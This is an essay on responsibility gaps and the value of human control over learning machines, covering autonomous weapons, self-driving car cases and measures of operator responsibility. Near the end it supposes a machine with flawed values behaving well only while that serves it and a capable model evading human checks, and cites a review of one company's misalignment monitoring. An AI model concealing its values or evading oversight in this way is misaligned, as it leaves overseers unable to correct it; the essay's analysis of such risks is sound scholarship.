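Matthias was writing about machines that work without supervision and keep learning from experience. A mechanical loom also works unsupervised, but it behaves predictably, so if it injures someone, the fault usually lies with a person who failed to foresee or prevent the injury. A learning machine can cause harm that nobody could have foreseen, even when it is working as its designers intended. In outline, the argument is:

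1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can know what it will do.
2. Nobody has enough control over a learning machine, or enough knowledge of what it will do.
3. The machine can't be responsible either, because it has no understanding of right and wrong.
4. So when such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody who is responsible.

Matthias wrote that this outcome conflicts with "our sense of justice and the moral framework of society" (quoted in Calderonio 2025, *The Start Button Problem*). But he didn't want people to give up learning machines. He thought we cannot do without them, because simpler machines can't handle the complicated tasks we now face (cited in Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024, *Artificial agents*).

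### Surrendering soldiers

The philosopher Robert Sparrow accepted the gap in 2007 and drew the opposite conclusion about weapons. He imagined an aircraft, flown by an AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The AI has not misidentified them, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. But Sparrow thought it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer, just as it is unfair to blame parents for what their children do after leaving home. He thought the machine couldn't be blamed either, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine can't suffer. Since a just war requires someone to be responsible for its deaths, he concluded that armies must not use such weapons.

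The comparison with parents is weak. Parents bring up children to live their own lives, while a commander sends out an aircraft to serve the commander's purposes. A commander who knows that an aircraft may decide to kill prisoners is reckless to send it.

The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that people want to punish someone for a serious harm, even when nobody deserves punishment. He called this mismatch a retribution gap and worried that it may lead people to pick a scapegoat or lose trust in the law.

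Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested part of this on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Each read a version of Sparrow's story, in which a general sends an aircraft to bomb a factory and the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was a human in one version and an AI in the other. People held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but the AI's average rating was still above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the middle in Japan. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human. The average rating for the general and pilot together was about the same in both versions.

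Many people therefore reject step 3, though hardly any philosophers in this debate do. This is worrying because a general or a manufacturer may escape blame when people blame the machine. But the experiment only partly supports Danaher, because it measured whom people held responsible, not whom they wanted to punish.

In a 2022 paper, Danaher later saw some good in responsibility gaps when people face tragic choices, in which they do something terrible whatever they choose. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients might be better off if a machine made the choice, because nobody would have to live with having made it. But somebody has to decide that the machine will choose, and by what rule. This moves the burden to a hospital board, which decides in advance without knowing the patients. The burden may well be lighter for the board than for the doctor, but the board is still responsible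 for the rule.

### The choice to use an unpredictable machine

Johannes Himmelreich and other philosophers deny step 2. They point out that people who deploy a learning machine know it is unpredictable and could have chosen not to use it. Daniel Tigard compares such machines to dogs that bite. If an owner lets a biting dog loose in a playground, nobody can predict which child it will bite, but we still hold the owner responsible.

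Sven Nyholm reaches a similar conclusion using the example of a bank robbery that an adult plans and supervises while a child carries the gun and does most of the work. We would hold the adult responsible as the senior partner in a joint action, and Nyholm holds the user of a self-driving car responsible for the same reason. Köhler reaches the same conclusion by treating the car as the user's instrument.

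*Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant 2024) describes the usual response to Himmelreich, that unpredictable machines are often the safest ones available, so more people would die if we refused to use them. Suppose that five in every 1,000 patients die when surgeons perform a certain operation, and two in every 1,000 die when a robot performs it. A hospital that uses the robot has chosen well, and if one of those two deaths has a cause nobody could have discovered, nobody is to blame for it.

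This is true, but it doesn't restore the responsibility gap. The hospital chose the robot, can explain why, and can stop using it, so it is responsible for that choice, even though the choice turned out to be a good one. Matthias's second step is plausible when applied to the single death but false when applied to the policy that led to it. Similarly, the UN experts' limits on area and duration give a commander control over a weapon's mission without control over each shot.

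The people whose decisions shaped a machine's behavior may not be the ones operating it. Calderonio imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a worker presses the start button. One day a part is missing, and the robots improvise a replacement instead of stopping. He thinks it may be too much to hold the worker fully responsible for the resulting car. That seems right if the worker was following instructions. But other people designed the robots to improvise and decided to run a production line that nobody could interrupt. If a car built this way kills its driver, they bear more responsibility than the worker does.

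### Answering for a harm without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, denies step 1, at least for one kind of responsibility. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's famous case of a lorry driver who has taken every precaution but runs over a child. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to call it bad luck and drive on. The child's parents can demand that he explain what happened, acknowledge his part in it and assure them that he took care.

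People have what Kiener calls strict moral answerability if they caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. They don't need to have done anything wrong.

When an AI system causes harm, many people usually meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has written software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan each have to answer for the whole crash, and rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, whose slices get smaller as more people share it.

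On this view there is too much responsibility, not too little. Nobody could demand an account from every engineer, tester, inspector and user who contributed to a crash, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that some of them could volunteer to give one, which would make it fair for others to demand it of them.

Many victims want more than answerability. Kiener replies that if the answers reveal a fault, people can still blame whoever committed it, and if they don't, it is unclear what blame would add. That is a reasonable defence, but it separates responsibility from control. The lorry driver couldn't have prevented the accident and still has to answer for it. So when a company names an executive who will answer for its machines, it gives victims someone to question without giving anyone more control over the machines.

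### Many hands

Others doubt that the problem has much to do with AI. Political theorists have long written about "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that none of them seems responsible. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap comes down either to this problem or to the question of whether groups can be responsible. If we look only at individuals, we face the problem of many hands; otherwise we have to accept that a collective, such as a company, can be responsible as a whole.

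A group can make a decision that none of its members wants. Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied how this happens. Suppose a company releases a self-driving car if a majority of its three safety engineers approve each of the car's main parts. If each engineer thinks a different part is unsafe, every part still gets at least two votes, so the company releases the car even though all three engineers think it shouldn't.

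| | Brakes safe? | Sensors safe? | Software safe? | Release the car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second engineer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third engineer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under the rule, yes |

Suppose three engineers vote on each part of a car, and the company's rule is to release the car if a majority approves every part. Every part passes by two votes to one, but each engineer votes against at least one part and so wants to hold the car back. If the car is released and crashes, each engineer can truthfully say they opposed the release. One could blame the company as an agent in its own right, or blame whoever wrote the rule. The same difficulty would arise with a product that isn't an intelligent machine, such as a ladder.

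Llorca Albareda is right that this problem isn't new, but a learning machine can make it worse in practice. An investigator can read the committee's minutes to find out who voted for what, but if the crash resulted from something the car's software learned, even the engineers may be unable to reconstruct how the software learned it.

### Gaps in responsibility and gaps in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks make the bolder claim that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which a machine or an organisation has done something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. They conclude that if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, so the two halves of the definition contradict each other.

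The argument works against that definition, but we can instead define a gap as a case in which a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Such a case is no more contradictory than a death by lightning. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call it an accident, and they offer a good explanation of why it can seem to be more than that. Sparrow asks us to imagine that a human pilot had bombed the soldiers, in which case somebody would deserve blame. But if the machine isn't a moral agent, we might do better to compare it with a small child. When a toddler knocks a vase off a balcony and it hits a passer-by, we ask whether whoever was looking after the child was careless, and we don't look for as much blame as an adult would have deserved for doing the same thing.

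They also answer the worry that companies could use machines to escape blame. An executive who uses a machine to do something wrong for that reason is to blame for doing so.

In their view, our concern should be control gaps. An agent has a control gap if its actual control over its behaviour falls short of the moral control it should have, or should at least imitate. A drunk driver has one, because alcohol makes him more dangerous than other people should have to accept. A careful driver who causes an accident because the sun dazzles her doesn't. The acceptable level of danger may be lower for a machine than for a person, since we forgive people some weaknesses that engineers could leave out of a machine. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close these gaps before anyone gets hurt.

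This question is more useful to a regulator than who to blame afterwards. But closing a control gap doesn't necessarily give people control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list meaningful human control as one of four remedies, alongside safety engineering, social control and machines that are themselves moral agents. The air-defence system that rightly ignored the city council might have no control gap, even though the council had lost control of it.

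In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) replaces the single idea of a responsibility gap with two. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame, and a control misalignment is a failure to distribute control properly. The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. After a crash, better records may show who made the decisive mistake, but they won't fix an arrangement that gave the safety driver only half a second to prevent it.

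### The clinician and the patient

Vallor and Vierkant think most of this debate is wrong to focus on knowledge and control. They call these "a red herring", because people often lack both even when no machine is involved. Psychologists have found that stereotypes, hunger, tiredness and unnoticed cues can affect people's decisions. When people explain their decisions afterwards, they sometimes make up reasons without realising it. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that researchers still dispute how reliable some of these findings are, but argue that if a lack of knowledge and control were enough to create a responsibility gap, we could make no sense of responsibility among humans.

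Philosophers such as Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer justify blame by what it does for people in the future. On this view, being responsible is a skill, like mountain biking, rather than a fixed trait, like lactose intolerance. People learn it from how others react to them, and they have to keep it up. When I hurt someone, their anger and my shame make me more careful. This works only if the other person is vulnerable to what I do and I am vulnerable to what they and everyone else think of me.

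A machine feels no shame. The people who build and run it could, but most of them never meet anyone it harms. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap, and illustrate it with three versions of a wrong diagnosis that leaves a patient permanently disabled:

- A clinician sees the patient and misses the disease. Even in hindsight she can't tell why. She and the patient both know that she has to answer for the mistake, and her reputation and career are at stake.
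- The patient uploads test results and gets the diagnosis from an AI system. A medical professional checks samples of the system's work as part of a large team but never deals with patients. Neither the patient nor anyone on the team knows who should answer.
- A medic has invented and built the system and is the only person who deploys it. The medic can't explain the diagnosis either, but clearly has to answer for it.

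Nobody can explain the mistake in any of the three cases, yet only the second seems to lack a responsible person. Vallor and Vierkant conclude that what matters is whether the patient has a relationship of trust with one identifiable person. They think the problem arises because many people are involved, rather than because knowledge and control are missing.

But the amount of control also varies across the examples. Although the clinician couldn't explain her judgement, she could have ordered another test or asked a colleague. The inventor could have tested the system for longer or withdrawn it. Each member of the team in the second version probably has much less power than either of them. So control can explain our verdicts on all three cases just as well as vulnerability can.

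To separate the two, we need somebody who is vulnerable but has no control. Vallor and Vierkant themselves describe such a person, an airline employee at a help desk. An automated system has cancelled a passenger's flight and will choose the replacement. The employee has to face the passenger's anger but can do little except point to an app. Vallor and Vierkant say that the employee isn't a fair target for blame. Since the employee is vulnerable, the reason must be that they have no influence over what happened.

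The reverse case supports the same conclusion. Suppose the clinician moves abroad the day after the misdiagnosis, and nobody there ever hears of it. She has nothing to fear from the patient, but she is still responsible. Vallor and Vierkant could reply that her responsibility will now benefit neither her nor her future patients. That is a good reason to want the people who run AI systems to face those whom the systems harm. A hospital could arrange this by naming a doctor to answer to the patient for each diagnosis. But unless that doctor can also overrule the software or have it withdrawn, the doctor can only take complaints, as a help desk does.

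Their point about psychology does help defenders of human control in another way. If people don't fully understand or control their own decisions, then even before there were intelligent machines, nobody met a standard of control that requires a perfectly self-aware and independent controller.

### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in the airline employee's position "moral crumple zones." A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator who takes the blame for a failure similarly protects the technology and the company that made it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, explain how this can happen without anyone planning it. Designers often keep a person in the loop to handle unexpected events, even when that person may be unable to.

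After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime and charged the woman in the driver's seat, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Her case fits Elish's description of a crumple zone in that she alone faced criminal charges for a death to which Uber's decisions had contributed. It fits only in part, because she had been watching a television show and could have stopped the car.

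In a later case, a Florida jury divided the fault. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

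On 1 August 2025 the jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). It was the first American verdict to hold the company liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation, according to the law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*.

The lawyers for Angulo and Benavides's family named three safeguards that the car lacked: a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sided with Tesla in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). It replied that no car from 2019 could have prevented the crash, because McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode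 the car's safety features. On this account, McGee had plenty of control but chose not to use it.

The other side can answer that Tesla helped persuade drivers they could relax. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 promotional video of a Tesla driving itself, with the message that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". The footage later turned out to be staged. Taken literally, the message describes a moral crumple zone, because the driver has legal responsibility but nothing to do.

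Jurors can compare how badly each party fell short of what it should have done, but the 33% doesn't measure how much of the death Tesla caused. If either an attentive driver or better safeguards would have prevented the death, the contributions are no easier to separate than those of the operator and machine that stopped 90 missiles together. Courts have long compared faults without first deciding where the human's action stopped and the machine's began.

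The verdict may not last, because Tesla appealed after Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) challenges only the punitive award, arguing that the jury itself found the driver primarily responsible. The case was still pending in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). If Tesla wins only on punitive damages, the jury's division of fault will stand.

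### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose a measure of how much a human contributes to decisions made with a machine. It uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about something, in bits. Entropy extends Ashby's logarithmic measure of variety to outcomes that aren't equally likely. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fully predictable result has an entropy of 0.

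For a crew that gets a recommendation from software and then decides whether to fire, the operator's share is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*),

where *Z* is the decision and *Y* is the recommendation. *H*(*Z*) is an observer's uncertainty about whether the crew will fire. *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen the recommendation. If the recommendation settles the matter, nothing remains, and the operator scores 0. If it makes no difference to what the crew does, all the uncertainty remains and the operator scores 1.

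Suppose the software recommends firing half the time, and the operator departs from its advice 5% of the time in each direction. The crew then fires in half of all cases, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. An observer who has seen the recommendation can predict the decision with 95% confidence. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.216 + 0.070 ≈ 0.29 bits,

and the operator's share is about 0.29. Other rates of departure give these scores:

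| How often the operator departs from the advice | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of the time | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The last two rows look strange. An operator who ignores the screen and tosses a coin scores 1. One who always does the opposite of what the software recommends scores 0, because an observer can predict every decision from the advice. The score also depends on the advice varying. If the software recommended firing every time, its advice would carry no information, so an operator who refused even once in 1,000 cases would score 1.

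Douer and Meyer can set some of these cases aside because, in their weapons example, they assume a rational operator who knows how good the software is and has some information of their own. They also assume that the system's behaviour doesn't change over time. Under these assumptions, they find that the human's share of responsibility is often low even when the human has important tasks. They conclude that general policies of keeping humans in the loop or requiring "meaningful human control" are misleading.

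That conclusion goes too far, because a careful operator can also get a low score. Suppose two operators each approve 1,000 correct recommendations. One checks every track against a second radar and would have refused if anything had looked wrong, while the other approves without looking. Both score 0. If ten of the recommendations had been wrong and the careful operator had caught them all, that operator would still have scored only about 0.08. A perfect checker's score falls as the software improves, even though the checker's power to refuse stays the same.

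The score averages many decisions and is intended to help designers compare systems, so it isn't meant to settle what an operator did on a particular night. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) has since added measures for single past events. But the problem with the two operators arises from their identical decisions, not from averaging. They differ only in what they would have done if the software had been wrong.

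Another measure, which Douer and Meyer discuss but reject for their purposes, does depend on what could have happened. It gives an agent a responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would have made the agent's choice decisive. If three officers decide by majority and all vote to fire, no single vote is decisive, but each would have been if one other officer had voted differently. So *N* is 1 and each officer's responsibility is 1/2. If an operator could have stopped a launch by refusing, the operator's choice was already decisive, so *N* is 0 and the operator's responsibility is 1.

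This measure counts the careful operator's ability to refuse, but it gives the careless operator the same score because both had that ability. It measures authority, while Douer and Meyer's score measures how far decisions vary independently of the advice, so neither can identify the operator who was paying attention.

An army that knows how often the software is wrong can still use their score to expose a false claim of control. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases and the operator departs from it in only 1%, the operator is correcting at most a tenth of its mistakes. When the software has been right every time, the army can tell the two operators apart only by running an exercise with planted false labels.

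## What human control is worth when humans are fallible

An exercise with planted false labels can show whether an operator can stop a bad launch, but an operator with that ability can also stop a good one. If people judge worse than the machine, leaving them in control leads to more deaths, and defenders of human control have to explain what makes up for those deaths.

### The soldier who doesn't exist

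The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that nearly every critic of autonomous weapons compares them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons clearly, is immune to fear and anger, and reliably does what he decides to do. Real soldiers are tired and frightened, and they tend to see what they expect to see. Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than people ever have.

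Soldiers' records partly support him. About half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from mistaken identity, according to the research organisation CNA (2018). Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. These cases show how badly people can judge, but they do not show that software would have judged better, since it can also misclassify a sickle as a weapon.

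Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that the critics' argument doesn't depend on soldiers being good. A machine doesn't understand what a life is worth or what it is to die violently, and they think this matters even if soldiers are badly flawed. The laws of war were written for people, with human failings in mind, so Schwarz and Renic doubt that a machine can fit into them at all.

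They also accuse Heller of comparing real humans with an ideal machine. One of his figures, a recognition accuracy of 94.78%, comes from the company that makes the software. Another, of nearly 95%, comes from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. They point to Project Maven for a more realistic picture. There, a person may approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each.

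In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) accepts the warning about companies' claims but says his argument doesn't depend on them. He would let a state use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the state could prove that the weapon obeys the law there at least as well as soldiers would. He expects weapons to pass this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, and perhaps never in close fighting in a city. He thinks the law requires less understanding than his critics suppose, because it mostly depends on visible signs. For example, a soldier who privately wants to surrender hasn't done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller concedes that some cases do need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

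He then asks his critics whether they would still object if the weapons killed fewer civilians. Those who would are accepting extra deaths to keep killing in human hands, while the others disagree with him only about the evidence. Schwarz and Renic give both kinds of argument, and the one about evidence is better. A machine's lack of understanding matters a great deal if it leads to worse decisions, but it is hard to see why a village should suffer more casualties so that the people who cause them can understand what they have done. Heller's prediction is still unproven, though, and the burden of proof he puts on states is harder to meet than it looks.

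### Operators who learn to agree

The philosopher Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, shares the aims of people who want human control, but worries that the control they get will often be an illusion. One of her examples is CODE, an American project in which one person supervises a group of drones. That person appears to have three chances to exercise control: drawing a box on a map for the drones to search, confirming each target the drones find, and accepting or rejecting the plan of attack.

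But developers test such a system together with its operators, and when the results are poor, the developers often change what the operators see. Davidovic imagines testers who wrongly distrust the software whenever a target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The developers remove the misleading image, and the testers begin to correctly agree with the software. She asks how much control the operator still has after enough such changes.

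Some invented numbers show why well-meaning developers might do this. The software judges 1,000 objects and gets 20 wrong.

| | Software's mistakes that the operator corrects | Correct answers that the operator overturns | Mistakes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Revised screen | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The revised screen gives better results, so the developers choose it, although the operator now approves everything. Then the enemy learns to disguise its vehicles, and the software gets 200 objects wrong instead of 20. If the first operator still caught half of the software's mistakes and overturned correct answers at the same rate as before, there would be about 112 mistakes, compared with 200 under the revised screen. The developers have given up protection against new conditions for a small gain under the old ones. They couldn't have learned this from their tests,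 which covered only the old conditions.

Davidovic, by contrast, argues that if a system works better without a person approving each target, safety can't justify keeping the person. She also argues that overselling human judgement makes us neglect other remedies, including not using AI at all for some purposes. She is right about operators who only appear to decide. But if conditions are likely to change, the table gives a reason to preserve an operator's ability to disagree, even when it slightly worsens the average result.

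### Weapons that nobody can call back

Davidovic also doubts that it matters morally whether an operator picks out one target or draws a box and defines the targets within it, if the information is equally good. Wood defends some off-the-loop weapons on similar grounds. An anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations may be able to tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Someone who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. Its hardware sets further limits, since a weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away.

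Wood argues that people who demand control over each individual attack are asking for a ban without calling it one, and that the ban would also cover existing anti-missile defences. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has published a similarly broad view, that human control is "the set of structures humans create to manage the conduct of war".

Wood thinks people may decide more when they use such a weapon than when they stay in the loop. To launch the anti-tank weapon responsibly, someone must first think about what is in the area and what could go wrong. An analyst who gets a list of targets from software sees the software's answer first, and may stop judging altogether. This is a fair objection to measuring control by how closely people stay in the loop. But it holds only if users act in good faith and know their weapon, and Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

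But he is too generous about what counts as control. In his view, a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is merely using it negligently. That person controls whether the gun fires but not where the bullets land, which is what endangers other people. Limits set in advance give people control over a weapon's effects only to the extent that those limits rule out unwanted effects.

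The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) would prohibit off-the-loop weapons but allow some that a human can override. He finds it very hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override, since a weapon with one can still operate automatically until somebody intervenes. One reason is that the enemy can jam the radio link an override depends on. An army could program the weapon to abort its mission when it loses contact, but then jamming would defeat it every time. So the case for an override is strong for a weapon that roams widely for days, but weaker for one that searches an empty stretch of sea for twenty minutes.

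An override may also come too late to help. Miller describes an attack by so many aircraft that nobody could judge each one, but a commander could still decide whether to start the automatic defence and could halt it at any time. He thinks this much control can be enough when no civilians are nearby. In a harder case, a single attacker approaches a populated area and nobody has time for an informed decision. The operator could still stop the machine but would be guessing. If the machine is right and the operator stops it, the attacker may kill a great many people. Miller calls this a dilemma and thinks the answer may differ from one war to another.

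### An order to stop on the motorway

Even an override that works perfectly can do harm. In an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a self-driving car immediately obeys every spoken order. A passenger on a motorway tells it to stop, and it brakes in traffic and causes a crash.

The example shows that direct control can be dangerous, but it is less of a problem for human control than it seems. The passenger presumably wanted to get out of the car alive. A car that pulled over at the next safe place, like a good chauffeur, would serve that goal much better, and the passenger would lose control only of the braking. Designers can therefore let a machine decide how to stop, within limits that people have agreed on, while a person still decides whether to stop.

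The distinction won't settle every case. If a passenger ordered the car to drive into a crowd, almost everybody else would want it to refuse. We'd say a car that refused was safer and less under its passenger's control.

### A poor check on an unknown machine

Heller sensibly concludes that armies should keep people in the loop only for weapons they can't trust. But it's hard to tell which weapons can be trusted, because a good record is weaker evidence about a machine than about a group of people.

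If 1,000 soldiers each have a one in 1,000 chance of making a fatal mistake on any given day, they make about one a day between them. Suppose an army replaces them with 1,000 copies of a program, and each day there is a one in 1,000 chance of a situation that makes every copy fail. The average is still one mistake a day, but on nearly all days there are none, and about once in three years there are 1,000 in a day. In a trial of 100 days, the army would have a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes, and would probably conclude that the program was far safer than the soldiers.

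A machine with bad values would be worse than this, because it might behave well for as long as behaving well served its purpose. This gives defenders of human control an argument that doesn't require people to be wise, or even better than the machine on an ordinary day. Let *p* be the probability that the machine has a serious hidden flaw, *L* the harm it would then do if nobody checked it, and *c* the share of that harm that a human check would prevent. Let *k* be the harm that people do when they interfere with a sound machine. The check is worth having if

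*pcL* > (1 − *p*)*k*.

Suppose the flaw would kill 10,000 people, the human check would prevent 30% of those deaths, and needless interference would kill five people. Then the check is worth having if *p*, the probability of the flaw, is above 5/3,005, or about 0.17%. Even people this fallible are therefore worth keeping as a check unless we are more than 99.8% sure that the machine doesn't have the flaw.

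The argument is easy to abuse. Anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can use it to justify any check, however burdensome, so they should have to explain how the machine could do that much harm. The argument also fails if *c* is close to zero, as it would be for the operator with the revised screen. And *k* can be very large. Miller wants a shutdown to leave people no worse off than if they had never switched the machine on. That is reasonable for a weapon on patrol but hard to achieve for an air-defence battery in the middle of an attack.

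Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that the model should generally put safety first when aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development. Its reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This reason doesn't depend on the people in charge having better judgement than the model. A model with flawed values could be just as confident in them as a model with good ones, so people can't use a model's confidence to judge whether its values are good.

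Anthropic has also claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (goals that differ from what people want) in its models was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated 20 October 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based partly on examples left out of the public version, METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

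In terms of the formula, METR's agreement rested more on a small *L* than on a small *p* or a large *c*. But *L* will not stay small as companies make their models more capable, and *c* will probably fall, because a more capable model would be better at evading a check. People will therefore need control most when it is hardest to keep, unless researchers first find a way to verify a model's values. If they do, this argument for control will no longer apply, which is consistent with Anthropic's wording about a phase of development.

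### Self-control and domination

Some people would want control even over a machine they could trust completely. To explain why, Sven Nyholm compares self-control, which seems good in itself, with control over another person, which seems bad in itself. The Stoics treated self-control as part of virtue, Kant thought it could belong to a person's inner worth, and crowds admire a gymnast's command of her body without asking what it is for. Slavery is the extreme case of control over another person.

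Nyholm applies the contrast to machines. If a machine pursues its user's goals, we can see it as an extension of the user's agency. Keeping control of it is then a form of self-control, and losing control is like getting drunk and losing control of a car. The same applies to an organisation, such as a hospital that loses track of what its diagnostic software is doing. But if a machine were a person, full control over it would be domination. Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons. He still thinks a robot that looks and acts like a human being can represent one, so wanting to control it completely symbolises something we rightly condemn. But leaving such a robot uncontrolled might be dangerous, so he would avoid building humanlike robots without a strong reason, such as therapy for autistic children.

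In reply, the philosopher Daniela Vacek questions both halves of the worry. First, people want considerable control, but hardly anybody wants complete control. Even a jealous husband who decides whom his wife may meet doesn't want to decide how often she blinks, and a machine that needed instructions for everything would be of little use. Second, considerable control over another person is often fine. Parents have it over children, generals over soldiers, and heads of research projects over their teams. It becomes wrong when they exceed their role, as when an employer interferes with an employee's religion. So Vacek would ask whether the owner of a humanlike robot is more like a reasonable employer or an abusive partner.

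Vacek is right that control over persons isn't always wrong, but in the examples, employees can resign and children grow up, and a robot would have no similar way out. If a machine really were a person, its owner could also switch it off or rewrite what it cares about, which no employer can do to an employee. Limiting those powers to a role would remove only part of the objection. For machines that merely look like people, Nyholm's own remedy seems sufficient. If controlling such a robot is a bad symbol, we can give it a different shape and keep the ability to stop it.

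The critics' evidence of entanglement appears to strengthen the case for control as self-control, even where it shows how hard control is to get. They say that people perceive, judge and act through their machines. If so, whoever controls a machine influences how its user perceives and judges. If a stranger secretly alters a line in Otto's notebook, the harm goes beyond damage to his property, because Otto will walk to the wrong museum believing that he remembered the way. The more a machine is part of someone's thinking, the more that person has at stake in controlling it.

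But a machine doesn't become an extension of its user just by being close to them. Nyholm's *Control, Personal Autonomy and Behaviour Change Technologies* describes a 2018 Apple Watch commercial in which a man on a sofa sees a second version of himself look at his watch. The watch displays "time to stand!", and both versions stand up. If the man bought the watch because he wanted to sit less, it helps him do what he had already decided to do, much as an alarm clock does. If his health insurer chose the target and charges him more when he misses it, the insurer is influencing him through the same watch, even though he makes the same movement.

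Otto also owns his notebook, while the company behind a digital assistant can change it overnight for millions of users. If control matters because the machine has become part of how someone thinks, it matters that this particular person has the control. Control by the company's engineers is still human control, but it doesn't give users control over their own thinking.

### Which humans?

The phrase "human control" obscures this difference. Miller points out that since machines can't make moral judgements, they can only apply those of "a small number of human beings", namely programmers, commanders and perhaps the politicians above them. He gives the example of the Israeli army's AI targeting in Gaza, which, as he understands it, follows a very permissive rule about how many civilians a strike may endanger to kill one suspected terrorist. If he is right, such software is under human control,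 and that is part of what makes it dangerous, because it consistently applies the rule that people chose.

Human soldiers sometimes refuse to kill. Heller thinks this does little to make war more humane, because compassion comes with anger and prejudice, and because sparing an enemy who may lawfully be killed can have bad consequences later. That may be true when the orders are lawful, but it leaves out soldiers who refuse orders to fire on a crowd. Heller's test compares how well soldiers and machines obey the law, so it ought to include how each responds to a commander who wants to break it. A weapon might obey the law better than soldiers do under a good government but much worse under a bad one.

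Nyholm's contrast applies here too. An obedient army of machines would be, in effect, an extension of its ruler's will, and a form of domination for everybody it could threaten. Martha Nussbaum, whom Nyholm cites, counts control over one's environment among the capabilities that a good life requires, and this includes the right to take part in politics. On that view, people can lose something valuable even if every machine in the country is under human control, because they have no share in that control.

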